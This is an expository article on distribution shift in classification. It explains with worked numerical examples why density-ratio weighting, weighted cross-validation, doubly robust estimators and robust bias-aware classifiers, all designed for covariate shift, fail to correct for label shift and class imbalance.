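# How label shift and class imbalance defeat density-ratio weighting and distributionally robust learning built for covariate shift

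## Covariate shift, label shift and class imbalance defined

A classifier assigns a class label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a chest X-ray or "spam" to an email. Its developers train it on labeled examples, then apply it to unlabeled inputs. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distributions of these two sets of data, and it can make a classifier that did well in testing perform badly. Many methods of correcting for it assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. That assumption usually fails when only the class proportions change, as they do when a disease spreads. The corrections can then fail to reduce the classifier's errors, or even increase them.

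The source distribution p generates the labelled training data, and the target distribution q generates the data the classifier will be used on. The input is x and the class label is y. The developer has pairs (x, y) from p but only unlabelled inputs x from q, and wants the classifier to make few errors on data from q.

Every method for this setting has to assume that p and q have something in common, because the task is impossible without further assumptions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a model that tells cats from dogs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the target but the pictures stay the same, no method could detect the swap from the unlabelled target pictures, let alone correct for it.

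### What each shift holds fixed

A joint distribution over inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

In the first product, p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y|x), the posterior, is the probability of each class given the input. In the second, p(y) gives the class proportions, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

Under covariate shift, the target input distribution q(x) differs from the training distribution p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The target joint distribution is then q(x) p(y|x). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits the assumption to a paper Shimodaira published in 2000. The textbook chapter's example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained only on photographs and applied only to cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the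 correct label is still the animal shown.

Under label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y), so the target distribution is q(y) p(x|y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia is more common, though infected lungs look the same as they did in August. They suspect the true rate is above 5%, because a classifier trained at the August rate will underestimate the probability of pneumonia when an image is ambiguous.

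The choice between the two assumptions often depends on causal reasoning. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more or less common without changing the symptoms it produces.

### Class proportions under covariate shift

The definition of covariate shift does not require the class proportions to stay fixed, although the phrase "only the inputs change" can suggest that it does. González, Moreo and Sebastiani point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) that researchers who assume covariate shift usually assume nothing further about whether p(y) or p(x|y) changes. At least one of them must change when p(x) does, because p(x) is the sum of p(y) p(x|y) over the classes.

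Covariate shift does restrict how the proportions can move. By the law of total probability, as Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, writes it for two classes, the target share of a class is the average of the source posterior over the target inputs:

q(y) = ∫ p(y|x) q(x) dx.

A hypothetical clinic records one input, whether a patient is young or old. In the source, half the patients are old, and a disease affects 2% of the young and 20% of the old, so 11% of all patients have it. The clinic then moves to a district where 80% of patients are old. If the risk within each age group stays the same, this is covariate shift, and the overall rate rises by about half, to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. Under covariate shift, the overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so it must lie between 2% and 20%. If the clinic later finds that 30% of its patients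 are ill, the assumption of covariate shift with age group as the input is false.

### Why label shift changes the posterior

Now suppose the clinic stays where it is and the disease rate rises from 11% to the same 16.4%, with the age profile of the sick and the age profile of the healthy both unchanged. This is label shift, and Bayes' rule shows what it does to the posterior. Write v(y) = q(y)/p(y) for the class ratio, the factor by which each class has grown or shrunk. Start from q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y)/q(x), replace p(x|y) with p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and the result is

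q(y|x) = v(y) p(y|x) / Σ v(y′) p(y′|x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, states a more general correction, which reduces to this one when the class-conditional distributions don't change. The denominator is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the factor by which the input x has become more or less common.

With two classes, the formula means that the target odds of the positive class at x equal the source odds times v(1)/v(0). If the class proportions have changed, this multiplier is not 1, so the posterior changes at every input that could have come from either class. In the clinic, the multiplier is about 1.59, which raises an old patient's probability of disease from 20% to about 28% and a young patient's from 2% to about 3%. About 52% of patients are old, compared with 80% after the move in the earlier case. The two targets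 have the same overall disease rate but different posteriors, and a classifier that keeps its source posterior is correct only in the earlier case.

Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) equals w(x) under covariate shift and v(y) under label shift. Both assumptions can therefore hold at once only if w(x) equals v(y) for every combination of input and class that occurs in the source. If an input could belong to either of two classes, those classes must have the same ratio v. With only two classes, equal ratios would mean that the class proportions did not change, so label shift and covariate shift coincide only when the classes never overlap, meaning that the input determines the label. If the rule from input to label is also the same in the source and the target, unlike in the swap of cats and dogs, covariate shift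 holds however the inputs change, and the class proportions can change too. With more classes, the two shifts can also coincide in the narrow case where overlapping classes, such as cats and lynxes, become more common by the same factor.

The textbook chapter notes that when covariate shift and label shift both hold, methods built on label shift are often the better choice, because labels are simpler to work with than the inputs, such as images, that covariate-shift methods use. Many real shifts satisfy neither assumption, and some researchers model joint shifts by replacing w(x) and v(y) with the product of a function of x and a function of y.

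Whether covariate shift holds also depends on which inputs the developer records. If the clinic that moved district stops recording age, it has no input left, and covariate shift requires only that the disease rate stay at 11%. The rate is 16.4%, so the assumption no longer holds once age is dropped. In his 2022 paper, Tasche proves more generally that a reduced set of inputs is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift, for every target that the source covers, only if it gives the same source posterior as the full set. Label shift is preserved under any such reduction, because if the full inputs of each class keep their distribution, so does anything computed from them.

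### Class imbalance is something else

Class imbalance means that some classes are much rarer than others within a single distribution, while label shift is a difference between two distributions. Either can occur without the other. The August X-rays are severely imbalanced, with one case of pneumonia per thousand patients, but there would be no label shift if that rate stayed the same. Developers often train image classifiers on equal numbers of pictures per category (the textbook chapter mentions 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each) and then deploy them where some categories are far more common than others, so the label shift is large even though the source is balanced. The January clinic has both, since pneumonia is rare in the source and its rate has risen.

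Class imbalance and label shift need different remedies. Imbalance leaves a developer with few examples of the rare class, so more data from the same source would help. Under label shift, a classifier trained on unlimited source data would still learn the wrong posterior for the target.

### Importance-weighted training

The standard correction for either shift is to let some training examples count for more than others. Developers want to minimise the risk on the target, meaning the expected value under q of a loss ℓ(f(x), y) that measures how badly the classifier f does on an example. They have labels only from p. But an average under q is also a weighted average under p:

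E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_p[ (q(x, y)/p(x, y)) ℓ(f(x), y) ].

This identity needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but computing the weight requires one because the weight depends on target labels, which are unavailable. Under covariate shift, the numerator is q(x) p(y|x) and the denominator is p(x) p(y|x), so p(y|x) cancels and leaves w(x). Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels and leaves v(y). Training then minimises the average of w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n source examples, or the same average with v(yᵢ) in place of w(xᵢ). A source example with weight 3 counts as much as three with weight 1.

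Weighting works only if every input that occurs in the target can also occur in the source. If an input never occurs in the source, its density ratio is infinite, and no weighting of the source data can make up for the missing examples. The shift from photographs to cartoons probably violates this condition, because hardly any training photograph resembles a cartoon, even though the posterior may well be the same. The corresponding condition for label shift is much milder, requiring only that every class in the target also appear in the source.

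Large finite weights also cause problems. Kimura and Hino mention reports that plain density-ratio weighting is unstable in numerical experiments, and they describe two common fixes. One raises w(x) to a power λ between 0 and 1, which flattens the weights. The other uses q(x)/((1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x)), which cannot exceed 1/λ. The textbook chapter suggests capping the weights at a constant. All three methods add some bias to gain stability.

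A useful measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same variance as the weighted sample. For weights w₁, …, wₙ the usual formula is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Equal weights give n_eff = n. If ten examples out of 100 have weight 9 and the other ninety have weight 1/9, the weights still average 1, but n_eff is only about 12. For class ratios in a large sample, n_eff is about n divided by the sum of q(y)²/p(y) over the classes. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves an error bound for classifiers trained with class weights that includes the same sum, but doesn't call it an effective sample size.

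### Estimating the density ratio with a domain classifier

A developer has to estimate w(x) before using it. Estimating q(x) and p(x) separately and dividing is hard when x is an image or a long record. A popular shortcut is to train a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) lists Qin's 1998 work as the earliest of the probabilistic classification methods it extends.

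The developer pools the inputs from both samples, marks each one as source or target, and fits a model g(x) for the probability that an input came from the target. If a share s of the pool comes from the target, Bayes' rule gives

g(x) = s q(x) / (s q(x) + (1 − s) p(x)).

Dividing g(x) by 1 − g(x) gives the odds, s/(1 − s) times w(x). Rearranging, as *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) does, and using the sample sizes to estimate s, yields

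w(x) ≈ (n_source / n_target) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

The first factor is easy to forget and can matter a lot. Suppose there are 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, and g(x) = 0.25 at some x. The odds are 1/3, so without the first factor this input would seem rarer in the target. Multiplying by 9,000/1,000 = 9 gives a density ratio of 3, so the input is three times as common in the target as in the source. Tasche (2026) observes that developers can over- or under-sample either group when they train the domain classifier, because the resulting changes in the odds and the first factor cancel out.

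*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the same formula, with logistic regression as one possible domain classifier, and evaluates the fitted ratio only on source examples held out from the fit. Any classifier works if its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the inputs with g(x) near 0.25 come from the target. Kimura and Hino also review methods that fit the ratio directly, for example by matching the averages of many functions of x across the two samples. None of these procedures uses the class labels y, so they measure how the inputs have changed, whatever the cause.

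### The two-Gaussian example

We can compare methods by exact calculation on a small example with one numerical input x and two classes. Negatives follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and positives follow one with mean +1 and variance 1. Positives make up 50% of cases in the source and 10% in the target. The distribution of x within each class is the same in the source and target, so this is label shift, with class ratios v(1) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for positives and v(0) = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for negatives.

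The source posterior has a simple form. The logarithm of the ratio between the positive and negative densities at x is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/2 = 2x, and the equal class proportions add nothing to it. Hence

p(y = 1|x) = σ(2x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

The source posterior, σ(2x), is one half at x = 0 and about 0.88 at x = 1. A classifier that minimises errors on the source predicts "positive" whenever x is above zero. The class densities overlap at every x, so no input determines the class with certainty, and the target posterior differs from σ(2x) everywhere.

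## What density-ratio weights do when class proportions change

Weighting each source example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x) makes the source inputs resemble the target inputs but leaves the mix of labels at each input unchanged. That mix is the same in the target under covariate shift, but label shift changes it, so a classifier trained with these weights learns the wrong posterior even with exact weights and unlimited training data.

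### Weighted training still learns the source posterior

To see this, write out the weighted average loss on the source:

E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∫ p(x) (q(x)/p(x)) Σ p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) dx = ∫ q(x) Σ p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) dx,

where the sums run over the classes y. The weight turns p(x) into q(x) and does nothing to p(y|x). The result is the risk on a hypothetical population that combines the target's inputs with the source's posterior. When Kimura and Hino derive the weighting formula for covariate shift, their last step merges q(x) and p(y|x) into the target distribution q(x, y). That step is valid only because covariate shift makes the two posteriors equal.

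Without that assumption, the target risk differs from the weighted risk by

∫ q(x) Σ [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] ℓ(f(x), y) dx.

More source data would not shrink this gap, and neither would a better estimate of w(x), which doesn't appear in it.

Suppose the model is flexible enough to choose its prediction at each input separately. It can minimise the inner sum Σ p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) one input at a time, and the factor q(x) in front doesn't affect where the minimum lies. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, the minimum is at the source posterior. If the loss counts errors, the best prediction is whichever class is more likely at that input in the source. Unweighted training has the same solution, as does training with any other positive weight that depends on x alone. With unlimited data, capping the weights, flattening them or estimating them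 badly therefore makes no difference.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, note that covariate shift can make ordinary training fail when the model is not expressive enough. For a flexible model with plenty of data, then, density-ratio weights are unnecessary under covariate shift and useless under label shift. (Networks large enough to fit every training example pose a separate problem, since weights of any kind can lose their effect on them.)

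*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties of a training objective. An objective is risk-consistent if it equals the target risk for every classifier, and classifier-consistent if it has the same best classifier as the target risk. Half the target risk, for example, is classifier-consistent but not risk-consistent, because halving changes the value but not the minimiser. Log loss weighted by w(x) has neither property under label shift with overlapping classes.

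Fang and colleagues weight by the full ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y), which they can estimate because they assume a small set of labelled target examples. Without such labels, the data do not determine the full ratio unless the developer assumes a particular kind of shift, as Chow (2022) points out in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*. If the developer assumes label shift, the full ratio reduces to the class ratio v(y), which requires an estimate of the target class proportions.

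### The density ratio as an average of class ratios

Under label shift, w(x) is closely related to v(y). The target density of an input is the sum over classes of q(y) p(x|y), and each q(y) is v(y) p(y). Hence

q(x) = Σ v(y) p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) Σ v(y) p(y|x),

and dividing by p(x) gives

w(x) = Σ v(y) p(y|x).

The density ratio at x is therefore the average of the class ratios, taken over the labels that x could have in the source. If x could belong to only one class, w(x) equals that class's ratio; otherwise it lies between the ratios of the candidate classes. The correct weight for a labelled example is v(y), which depends on its actual label. Averaging loses that dependence, so a positive and a negative example at the same x get the same weight.

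With two classes, the identity becomes

w(x) = v(0) − (v(0) − v(1)) p(1|x),

so the density ratio is a straight-line function of the source posterior. This has an odd consequence for the domain classifier: it never sees a class label, yet the only way to do its job is to recognise the classes. In the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues, a model that tries to tell January X-rays from August X-rays has to learn what infected lungs look like, because nothing else about the images has changed.

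*Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift* (2022) uses this property to learn classes without any labels. It proves that an ideal domain classifier gives the same output throughout a region of the input space where only one class can occur, and never gives that output outside it. The proof also makes assumptions about how the class proportions differ between domains. Some such assumption is necessary, because if two classes grow by the same factor, a classifier that compares only one source with one target cannot tell them apart. In practice, the domain classifier will also pick up any other difference between the samples, such as a new scanner, so it learns the classes only in part.

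### The two-Gaussian example with density-ratio weights

In the two-Gaussian example, where positives fall from 50% of cases to 10%, the class ratios are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, and the source posterior is σ(2x). The identity gives

w(x) = 0.2 σ(2x) + 1.8 (1 − σ(2x)) = 1.8 − 1.6 σ(2x).

The weight is close to 1.8 far to the left, where nearly every example is negative. It passes through 1 at x = 0 and approaches 0.2 far to the right.

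These weights favour the region where negatives are common, but a flexible model trained with them still learns σ(2x) and predicts "positive" whenever x is above zero. In each class, 15.9% of inputs lie on the wrong side of that threshold, so the error rate is 15.9% whatever the class proportions. A classifier that always predicted "negative" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

The best threshold is the point where the two classes are equally likely in the target. The source odds at x are e^(2x), and the target odds are one ninth of that, so the threshold is where e^(2x) = 9, at x ≈ 1.10. This threshold misses 53.9% of positives but wrongly flags only 1.8% of negatives. Its error rate is 0.1 × 53.9% + 0.9 × 1.8%, or about 7.0%.

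Source examples near x = 1.10 show the problem most clearly. About nine in ten are positive. The density ratio there is 0.36, so all ten get weight 0.36 and the positives still outweigh the negative by nine to one. With class ratios as weights, each positive gets 0.2 and the negative gets 1.8, so the nine positives also total 1.8. This makes the two classes even, as they are among target inputs at that point.

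The learned probabilities are wrong for the same reason. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses a similar pair of classes, balanced in the source and split 20% to 80% in the target. It shows that even the best possible source classifier, which is perfectly calibrated on the source, needs a correction before it is calibrated on the target. In the two-Gaussian example, the model assigns a 90% probability to "positive" at x = 1.10, where only half the target inputs are positive.

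Label shift with two classes preserves the ranking of inputs by their probability of being positive, because it multiplies the odds by the same constant everywhere. The weighted classifier therefore orders the cases correctly, and a developer who checks only the ordering would not notice that the probabilities and the threshold are wrong. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) studies a broader class of shifts, in which the input distribution and the posterior both change but the source posterior remains an increasing function of the target posterior.

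#### The estimated share of positives

Averaging the source posterior over target inputs gives the right share of positives under covariate shift. Researchers in quantification, who study how to estimate class proportions in unlabelled data, call this standard estimator "probabilistic classify and count". Chow explains that it is biased under label shift because it relies on a classifier that has not been adjusted for the change the estimator is supposed to measure.

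The average of σ(2x) is about 77.5% among positives and 22.5% among negatives. If 10% of the target is positive, the overall average is 0.1 × 77.5% + 0.9 × 22.5%, or about 28%, nearly three times the true share of positives. Counting the inputs above the threshold of zero gives a slightly better estimate of about 23%. Chow notes that counting can succeed if the classes are perfectly separated, but that real classes almost never are.

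#### The loss of effective sample size

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. The average weight is 1, so in a large sample the effective size is n divided by the average of w(x)² over the source. That average equals the average of w(x) over the target, which is 1.8 − 1.6 × 0.28 ≈ 1.35. The effective sample size is therefore about 74% of n, so 10,000 weighted examples would give roughly the precision of 7,400 unweighted ones. For a flexible model, weighting causes this loss of precision without providing any correction.

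Weighting by class ratios would reduce the effective sample size more, to about 61% of n, because the density ratios are averages of the class ratios and so vary less. But it would lead to the target posterior.

### Models that cannot fit the posterior

The argument so far assumed a flexible model. A misspecified model cannot represent the true posterior under any parameter setting, so it must make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. With density-ratio weights, it fits best where target inputs are common. Under covariate shift, this is the intended benefit of weighting. Under label shift, the weights still improve the fit in that region, but they fit the model to the source posterior.

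The simplest misspecified model ignores x and predicts the same probability for every input. In the two-Gaussian example, it predicts 50% when trained without weights and 28%, the average of the source posterior, when trained with density-ratio weights. The true figure is 10%, so weighting removes only a little over half of the error.

It does not always help. Suppose the developer fits a model of the form σ(kx + b) by log loss, with the slope k fixed in advance and only b free. The correct slope is 2. At the best b, the average prediction has to match the average label, both computed with the weights, so every such model predicts about 28% positives on average over the target. How it gets there depends on the slope:

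- With k = 1, the predictions are too cautious. Unweighted training puts the threshold at zero, where the average prediction on the target is 34%. The weights pull this down to 28% by moving the threshold to about 0.37, which cuts the error from 15.9% to 10.3%.
- With k = 4, the predictions are too extreme. Unweighted training again puts the threshold at zero, but the average prediction is now only 24%. The weights raise it to 28% by moving the threshold to about −0.14. That is away from the best threshold of 1.10, and the error rises to 18.8%.

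Both models started with the same threshold and received exact weights. Whether weighting reduced or increased the error depended on how the model was wrong, which a developer usually doesn't know. So an improvement after weighting is poor evidence that the posterior has stayed the same.

### Estimators of the same ratio

The methods that fit w(x) directly, without a domain classifier, differ in what they minimise and how stable they are.

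Kernel mean matching weights the source examples so that a large collection of functions of x have the same averages in the weighted source sample as in the target sample. The collection is defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. In the version Lu and colleagues describe, each weight must lie between zero and a chosen maximum, and the weights must average close to 1. Kimura and Hino warn that matching finitely many averages does not guarantee that the weights equal the true ratio, so the method uses a kernel that covers infinitely many. The results depend heavily on the kernel's width and the strength of the regularisation, and Chow describes how to choose these settings as an open question.

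Least-squares importance fitting models the ratio as a weighted sum of fixed functions, g(x), and minimises the average squared difference between g(x) and w(x) over the source. The true w(x) is unknown, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

½ E_p[(g(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_p[g(x)²] − E_q[g(x)] + constant.

The middle term follows from the definition of w(x), because averaging w(x) g(x) over the source equals averaging g(x) over the target. A developer can estimate both remaining terms from unlabelled inputs and choose the settings by cross-validation. A variant drops the requirement that the ratio be non-negative, solves a system of linear equations instead, and then sets negative coefficients to zero.

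The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) models the ratio in a similar way. It picks the weights that bring the reweighted source distribution as close as possible to the target distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chow cites a comparison in which KLIEP converged much more slowly than least-squares fitting. Developers can also estimate the relative density ratio, a bounded ratio whose denominator mixes the source and target densities.

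All these estimates can be poor when the source and target are very different. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, telescoping density-ratio estimation, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the ratio for each link and multiplies the results. Better estimates help under covariate shift, but in the two-Gaussian example an ideal estimator would return 1.8 − 1.6 σ(2x), and a flexible model trained with those weights would have an error rate of 15.9%.

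### What the recent guarantees assume

Recent theoretical work has made density-ratio methods less sensitive to errors in the estimated weights and extended them to unbounded ratios, but none of these results covers a change in the posterior.

#### Doubly robust estimation

Ordinary weighting suffers directly from errors in the estimated ratio ŵ(x). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) introduced an estimator that adds a second ingredient, a pilot model f₀ that predicts y from x. The developer trains the pilot on the source and then chooses the final model f to minimise

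average over source examples of ŵ(x) [(y − f(x))² − (f₀(x) − f(x))²] + average over target inputs of (f₀(x) − f(x))².

The last term uses the pilot's predictions in place of the missing target labels. The first term uses the weighted source labels to correct the pilot's mistakes.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) bounds the estimator's excess target error with a finite amount of data. The bound is four times the product of ŵ's error and f₀'s error, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the model's complexity. The estimator is "doubly robust" because this product goes to zero if either error does and the other stays bounded. If both errors shrink at the slow rate of n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). For models that have a fixed number of parameters and can represent the truth, Lee and Ma prove a faster rate of 1/n that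 does not depend on how accurate ŵ and f₀ are.

Their first assumption is that the average of y given x is the same in the source and the target. This is weaker than covariate shift, because the spread of y around its average may change. For a class label coded as 0 or 1, however, the average of y given x is the posterior probability of the positive class, so assuming that it stays the same is equivalent to assuming covariate shift.

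Under label shift, both safeguards make the model learn the source posterior. If ŵ is exact, the terms containing (f₀(x) − f(x))² cancel on average, leaving the ordinary weighted loss, which is minimised by the source posterior p(1|x). If f₀ equals the source posterior, the first term no longer depends on f, and the second is smallest when f equals f₀. In the two-Gaussian example, the mean squared difference between the source and target posteriors over the target inputs is about 0.059, a root-mean-square gap of about 24 percentage points. The mean squared error of a flexible doubly robust model, measured against the target posterior, would therefore converge to about 0.059 rather than zero.

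#### Unbounded ratios

Many guarantees for weighted learning require w(x) to be bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example where it isn't. If the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x, the ratio grows without bound as x approaches zero. The paper's method first estimates a relative ratio, which is bounded, then truncates the estimate and converts it into an ordinary density ratio. The truncation limit rises with the sample size, so the estimate can eventually follow the true ratio however large it gets.

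Regression weighted by these estimates converges at nearly the same rate as regression weighted by the true ratio, provided there are enough unlabelled inputs. If all moments of the ratio are finite, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows as a power of the number of labelled examples. That power is 2 in the least smooth case the theory allows, so 1,000 labelled examples would need on the order of a million unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) studies a different family of estimators and also finds that the tails of the ratio are the critical factor in controlling the error.

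Both papers assume that the distribution of y given x is the same in the source and the target. Liu and colleagues' method converges to the single regression function that the two distributions share, but under label shift no such function exists. Label shift also does not create the problem they solve, because w(x) stays bounded as long as every target class occurs in the source. It is an average of class ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the two-Gaussian example, it stays below 1.8.

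#### Estimating averages over the target

In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) reduce the problem to estimating the average of a bounded function f over the target distribution, given only its values at the source inputs. They give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of weights obtained by logistic regression, for source and target distributions from the same exponential family, such as the Gaussian or Poisson. Their bound requires a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁸ for an error of ε, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples by 256. They also show that the standard analysis of kernel mean matching gives no better guarantee than a naive method that learns f on the source and averages its predictions over the target.

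The function f must be the same in both distributions. If a developer used the source posterior as f to estimate the share of positives in the target, the estimate would converge to 28% as the sample grew, which is not the true share. In the two-Gaussian example, a plain logistic regression on x would not recover the weights exactly either, because it fits log w(x) with a straight line, while the true log w(x) levels off at log 1.8 on one side and log 0.2 on the other.

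### Why importance-weighted cross-validation misses the error

Cross-validation may not reveal the problem, because it trains on part of the source data and tests on the rest, and so measures performance on the source. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by w(x) so that the average reflects the target inputs. Kimura and Hino reproduce the proof that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target error under covariate shift. Like their derivation of weighted training, the proof treats labels drawn from p(y|x) as target labels. They also cite experiments in which the weighted estimates were consistently too low, so the method can have problems even when its assumption holds.

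Under label shift, weighted cross-validation evaluates every classifier on a hypothetical population that combines the target's input distribution with the source's class posteriors. For the two-Gaussian example, the table compares the large-sample limits of ordinary and weighted cross-validation with the true error on the target.

| Threshold | Ordinary cross-validation | Weighted cross-validation | True target error |
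|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.10 | 27.9% | 22.3% | 7.0% |

For the threshold of zero, the weighted estimate happens to be exactly right, because the two classes in this example are mirror images. For the better threshold, it is more than three times the true error. The weights lower that estimate from 27.9% to 22.3%, which is not nearly enough to reverse the ranking of the two classifiers. A developer who relied on weighted cross-validation would keep the threshold of zero, which makes more than twice as many errors as the better one.

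## Minimax classifiers that scale confidence by the density ratio

Density-ratio weights change how much each training example counts, but another family of methods leaves the examples unweighted and uses the ratio to decide how confident each prediction should be. Liu and Ziebart (2014) proposed the first of these, the robust bias-aware classifier for covariate shift, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. They argued that a few source examples with very large weights can dominate weighted training and make the classifier overconfident on the target.

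### A game against an adversary who picks the labels

The classifier is the solution to a game. A predictor chooses class probabilities f(y|x) for every input, and an adversary then chooses label probabilities g(y|x) to make the predictor's log loss on the target inputs as large as possible:

min over f, max over g of E_q[−Σ g(y|x) log f(y|x)].

An unrestricted adversary would make every label uniformly random, so its labels must match certain averages in the source data. The developer picks a vector of features φ(x), such as the constant 1 and x itself. For each class y, the average of g(y|x)φ(x) over the source inputs must equal the average of φ(x) over the labelled source data, counting examples of other classes as zero. The constant feature forces the adversary to reproduce the source class proportions.

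Under log loss, the predictor's best reply to a known g is to copy it, and the order of play turns out not to matter. The solution is therefore the set of probabilities with the highest entropy, or uncertainty, on the target inputs among those that satisfy the constraints. To find it, give each class a coefficient vector θ_y for its constraints and each input a multiplier λ(x) that keeps its probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y|x) to zero gives

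−q(x)[log f(y|x) + 1] + p(x) θ_y·φ(x) + λ(x) = 0.

The first term contains q(x) because the entropy is an average over target inputs, and the second contains p(x) because the constraints are averages over source inputs. Dividing by q(x) leaves

f(y|x) ∝ exp[(p(x)/q(x)) θ_y·φ(x)].

Without the ratio, this would be ordinary logistic regression. The ratio is 1/w(x), the inverse of the weight that importance weighting uses.

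Fitting θ requires no target labels, because the gradient is the difference between the feature averages in the labelled source data and the averages that f implies on the source inputs. This works because Liu and Ziebart assume that labels follow the source posterior everywhere. The fit therefore minimises log loss on a hypothetical population with the target's inputs and the source's posterior, as density-ratio weighting does.

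### Why the predictions are cautious

A confident prediction helps to satisfy the constraints but lowers the entropy. Where inputs are common in the source and rare in the target, confidence helps a lot with the constraints and lowers the entropy only slightly, so the solution is most confident there. Where source examples are scarce, p(x)/q(x) is close to zero, every class score shrinks towards zero, and the class probabilities become nearly equal. At an input that never occurs in the source, which importance weighting cannot handle, they are exactly equal. Given a cartoon unlike any training photograph, for example, the method would assign 50% each to cat and dog.

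Liu and Ziebart tested this on four small public datasets, drawing source samples biased towards some inputs. They measured log loss in bits, where always answering 50% scores 1. With unbiased target samples, according to the reviews and author reply published by NeurIPS, the robust classifier scored 0.95 on a mushroom dataset, against 2.98 for weighted logistic regression and 3.90 for the unweighted version. It also had the lowest loss on two other datasets, but lost by 0.61 to 0.40 on the fourth, which concerned nursery applications. One reviewer complained that most of the scores were only slightly better than a uniform guess. Liu and Ziebart replied that a real system needs to give uncertain predictions when the evidence is poor. Their sampling depended only on the inputs, so the experiments test covariate shift, not label shift.

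The original method can also be too cautious. Liu and Ziebart (2017) reported in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that it can give nearly uniform predictions when the input has many dimensions. When they sorted documents into six categories after a change of language, its log loss was between 2.38 and 2.54, while assigning equal probabilities would give about 2.58. Their remedy lets the developer assume that some features generalise from source to target. If the developer assumes this of every feature, the method becomes importance weighting. The original method and importance weighting are therefore opposite ends of one family of methods, all of which assume that the posterior is unchanged.

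### Multiplying the scores when label shift requires adding to them

Under label shift, the correct target posterior is proportional to v(y) p(y|x), so the correction adds log v(y) to the score of each class, and this amount is the same at every input. The robust classifier instead multiplies all the scores at an input by p(x)/q(x).

Multiplying every class's score by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest, so with fixed coefficients the decision boundary stays where it was. Adding a constant to one class's score can change the highest-scoring class and so move the boundary.

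The multiplier also changes confidence in the wrong direction. Under label shift, w(x) is an average of class ratios, so it is small where the shrinking class dominates. Its inverse is large there, which makes the classifier more confident in the shrinking class. In the two-Gaussian example, the source score for "positive" over "negative" is 2x. The table shows how the probability of "positive" changes when the ratio multiplies that score.

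| x | p(x)/q(x) | Source posterior | Score multiplied by ratio | Correct target posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.56 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 1.10 | 2.78 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.37 | 0.982 | above 0.999 | 0.86 |

At x = 2, the classifier's confidence in "positive" should fall, but it rises almost to 1. At x = −2, its confidence in "negative" should rise to 0.998, but it falls to about 0.905. The rule lowers confidence where inputs have become more common, as if the source had little data there, although the source contains plenty of negatives near x = −2.

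These figures show only the direction of the effect, because the real method refits θ with the ratio in place.

#### What refitting changes

With a constant and x as features, solving the constraints numerically for the two-Gaussian example gives a score of about (p(x)/q(x))(2.12x − 0.61), which puts the threshold at about 0.29. The best threshold is 1.10, so refitting moves the boundary about a quarter of the way there.

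The movement comes from the constraint on source proportions. With the old coefficients, the ratio makes predictions on the right almost certain and those on the left less extreme. Both changes raise the average probability of "positive" over the source inputs. The constraint holds that average at 50%, so the fitted intercept has to be lower.

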